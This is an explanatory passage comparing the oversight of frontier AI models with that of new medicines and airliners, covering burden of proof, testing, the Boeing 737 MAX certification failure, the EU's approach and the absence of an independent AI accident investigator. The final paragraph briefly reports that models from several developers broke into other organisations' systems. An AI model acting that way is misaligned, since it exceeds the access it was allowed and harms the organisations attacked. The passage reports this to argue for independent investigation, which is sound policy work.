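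| | New medicine | New airliner | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The company, for a stated use | The manufacturer | Nobody has to prove safety before release |
| Who sets the standard? | The regulator | The regulator | Mostly the developer |
| Who runs most of the tests? | The company | The manufacturer | The developer |
| Who can stop a release? | The regulator | The regulator | The developer, and sometimes the government by special order |

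Companies do most of the testing in all three industries. A drug company pays for its own trials, but it has to show its data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can inspect the trial sites and refuse approval. An AI developer usually decides for itself what counts as a pass.

Drug companies also pay fees that cover much of the FDA's work on medicines, and critics think this makes the agency too friendly to the industry. But a company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient regulator, whereas an AI company that dislikes one auditor can hire another.

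A regulator can have all the necessary powers and still fail, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Boeing employees misled the agency about a flight-control system, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. AI regulators would depend even more on companies' knowledge, since many of the best experts work for the companies. Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model after its release, as the FAA withdrew the 737 MAX from service.

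Moving the burden of proof to AI developers would also require a standard they could meet, but a general-purpose model, unlike a medicine, has no fixed set of uses to test. If a law demanded proof of safety now, officials would have to either block every new frontier model or accept weak evidence as proof. As a middle course, the European Union lets developers release a general-purpose model without prior approval, but the European Commission can later require them to restrict or withdraw it.

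Governments could copy aviation's accident investigations sooner, because these don't require anyone to define a safe model first. After an American plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, can take the flight recorders, question the manufacturer and publish its findings. AI has no such body. *Who checks what AI can do?* (Holz, *Science*) complains that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what happened. An investigator with a legal right to Anthropic's transcripts could repeat the company's search for similar incidents without relying on an Anthropic model.
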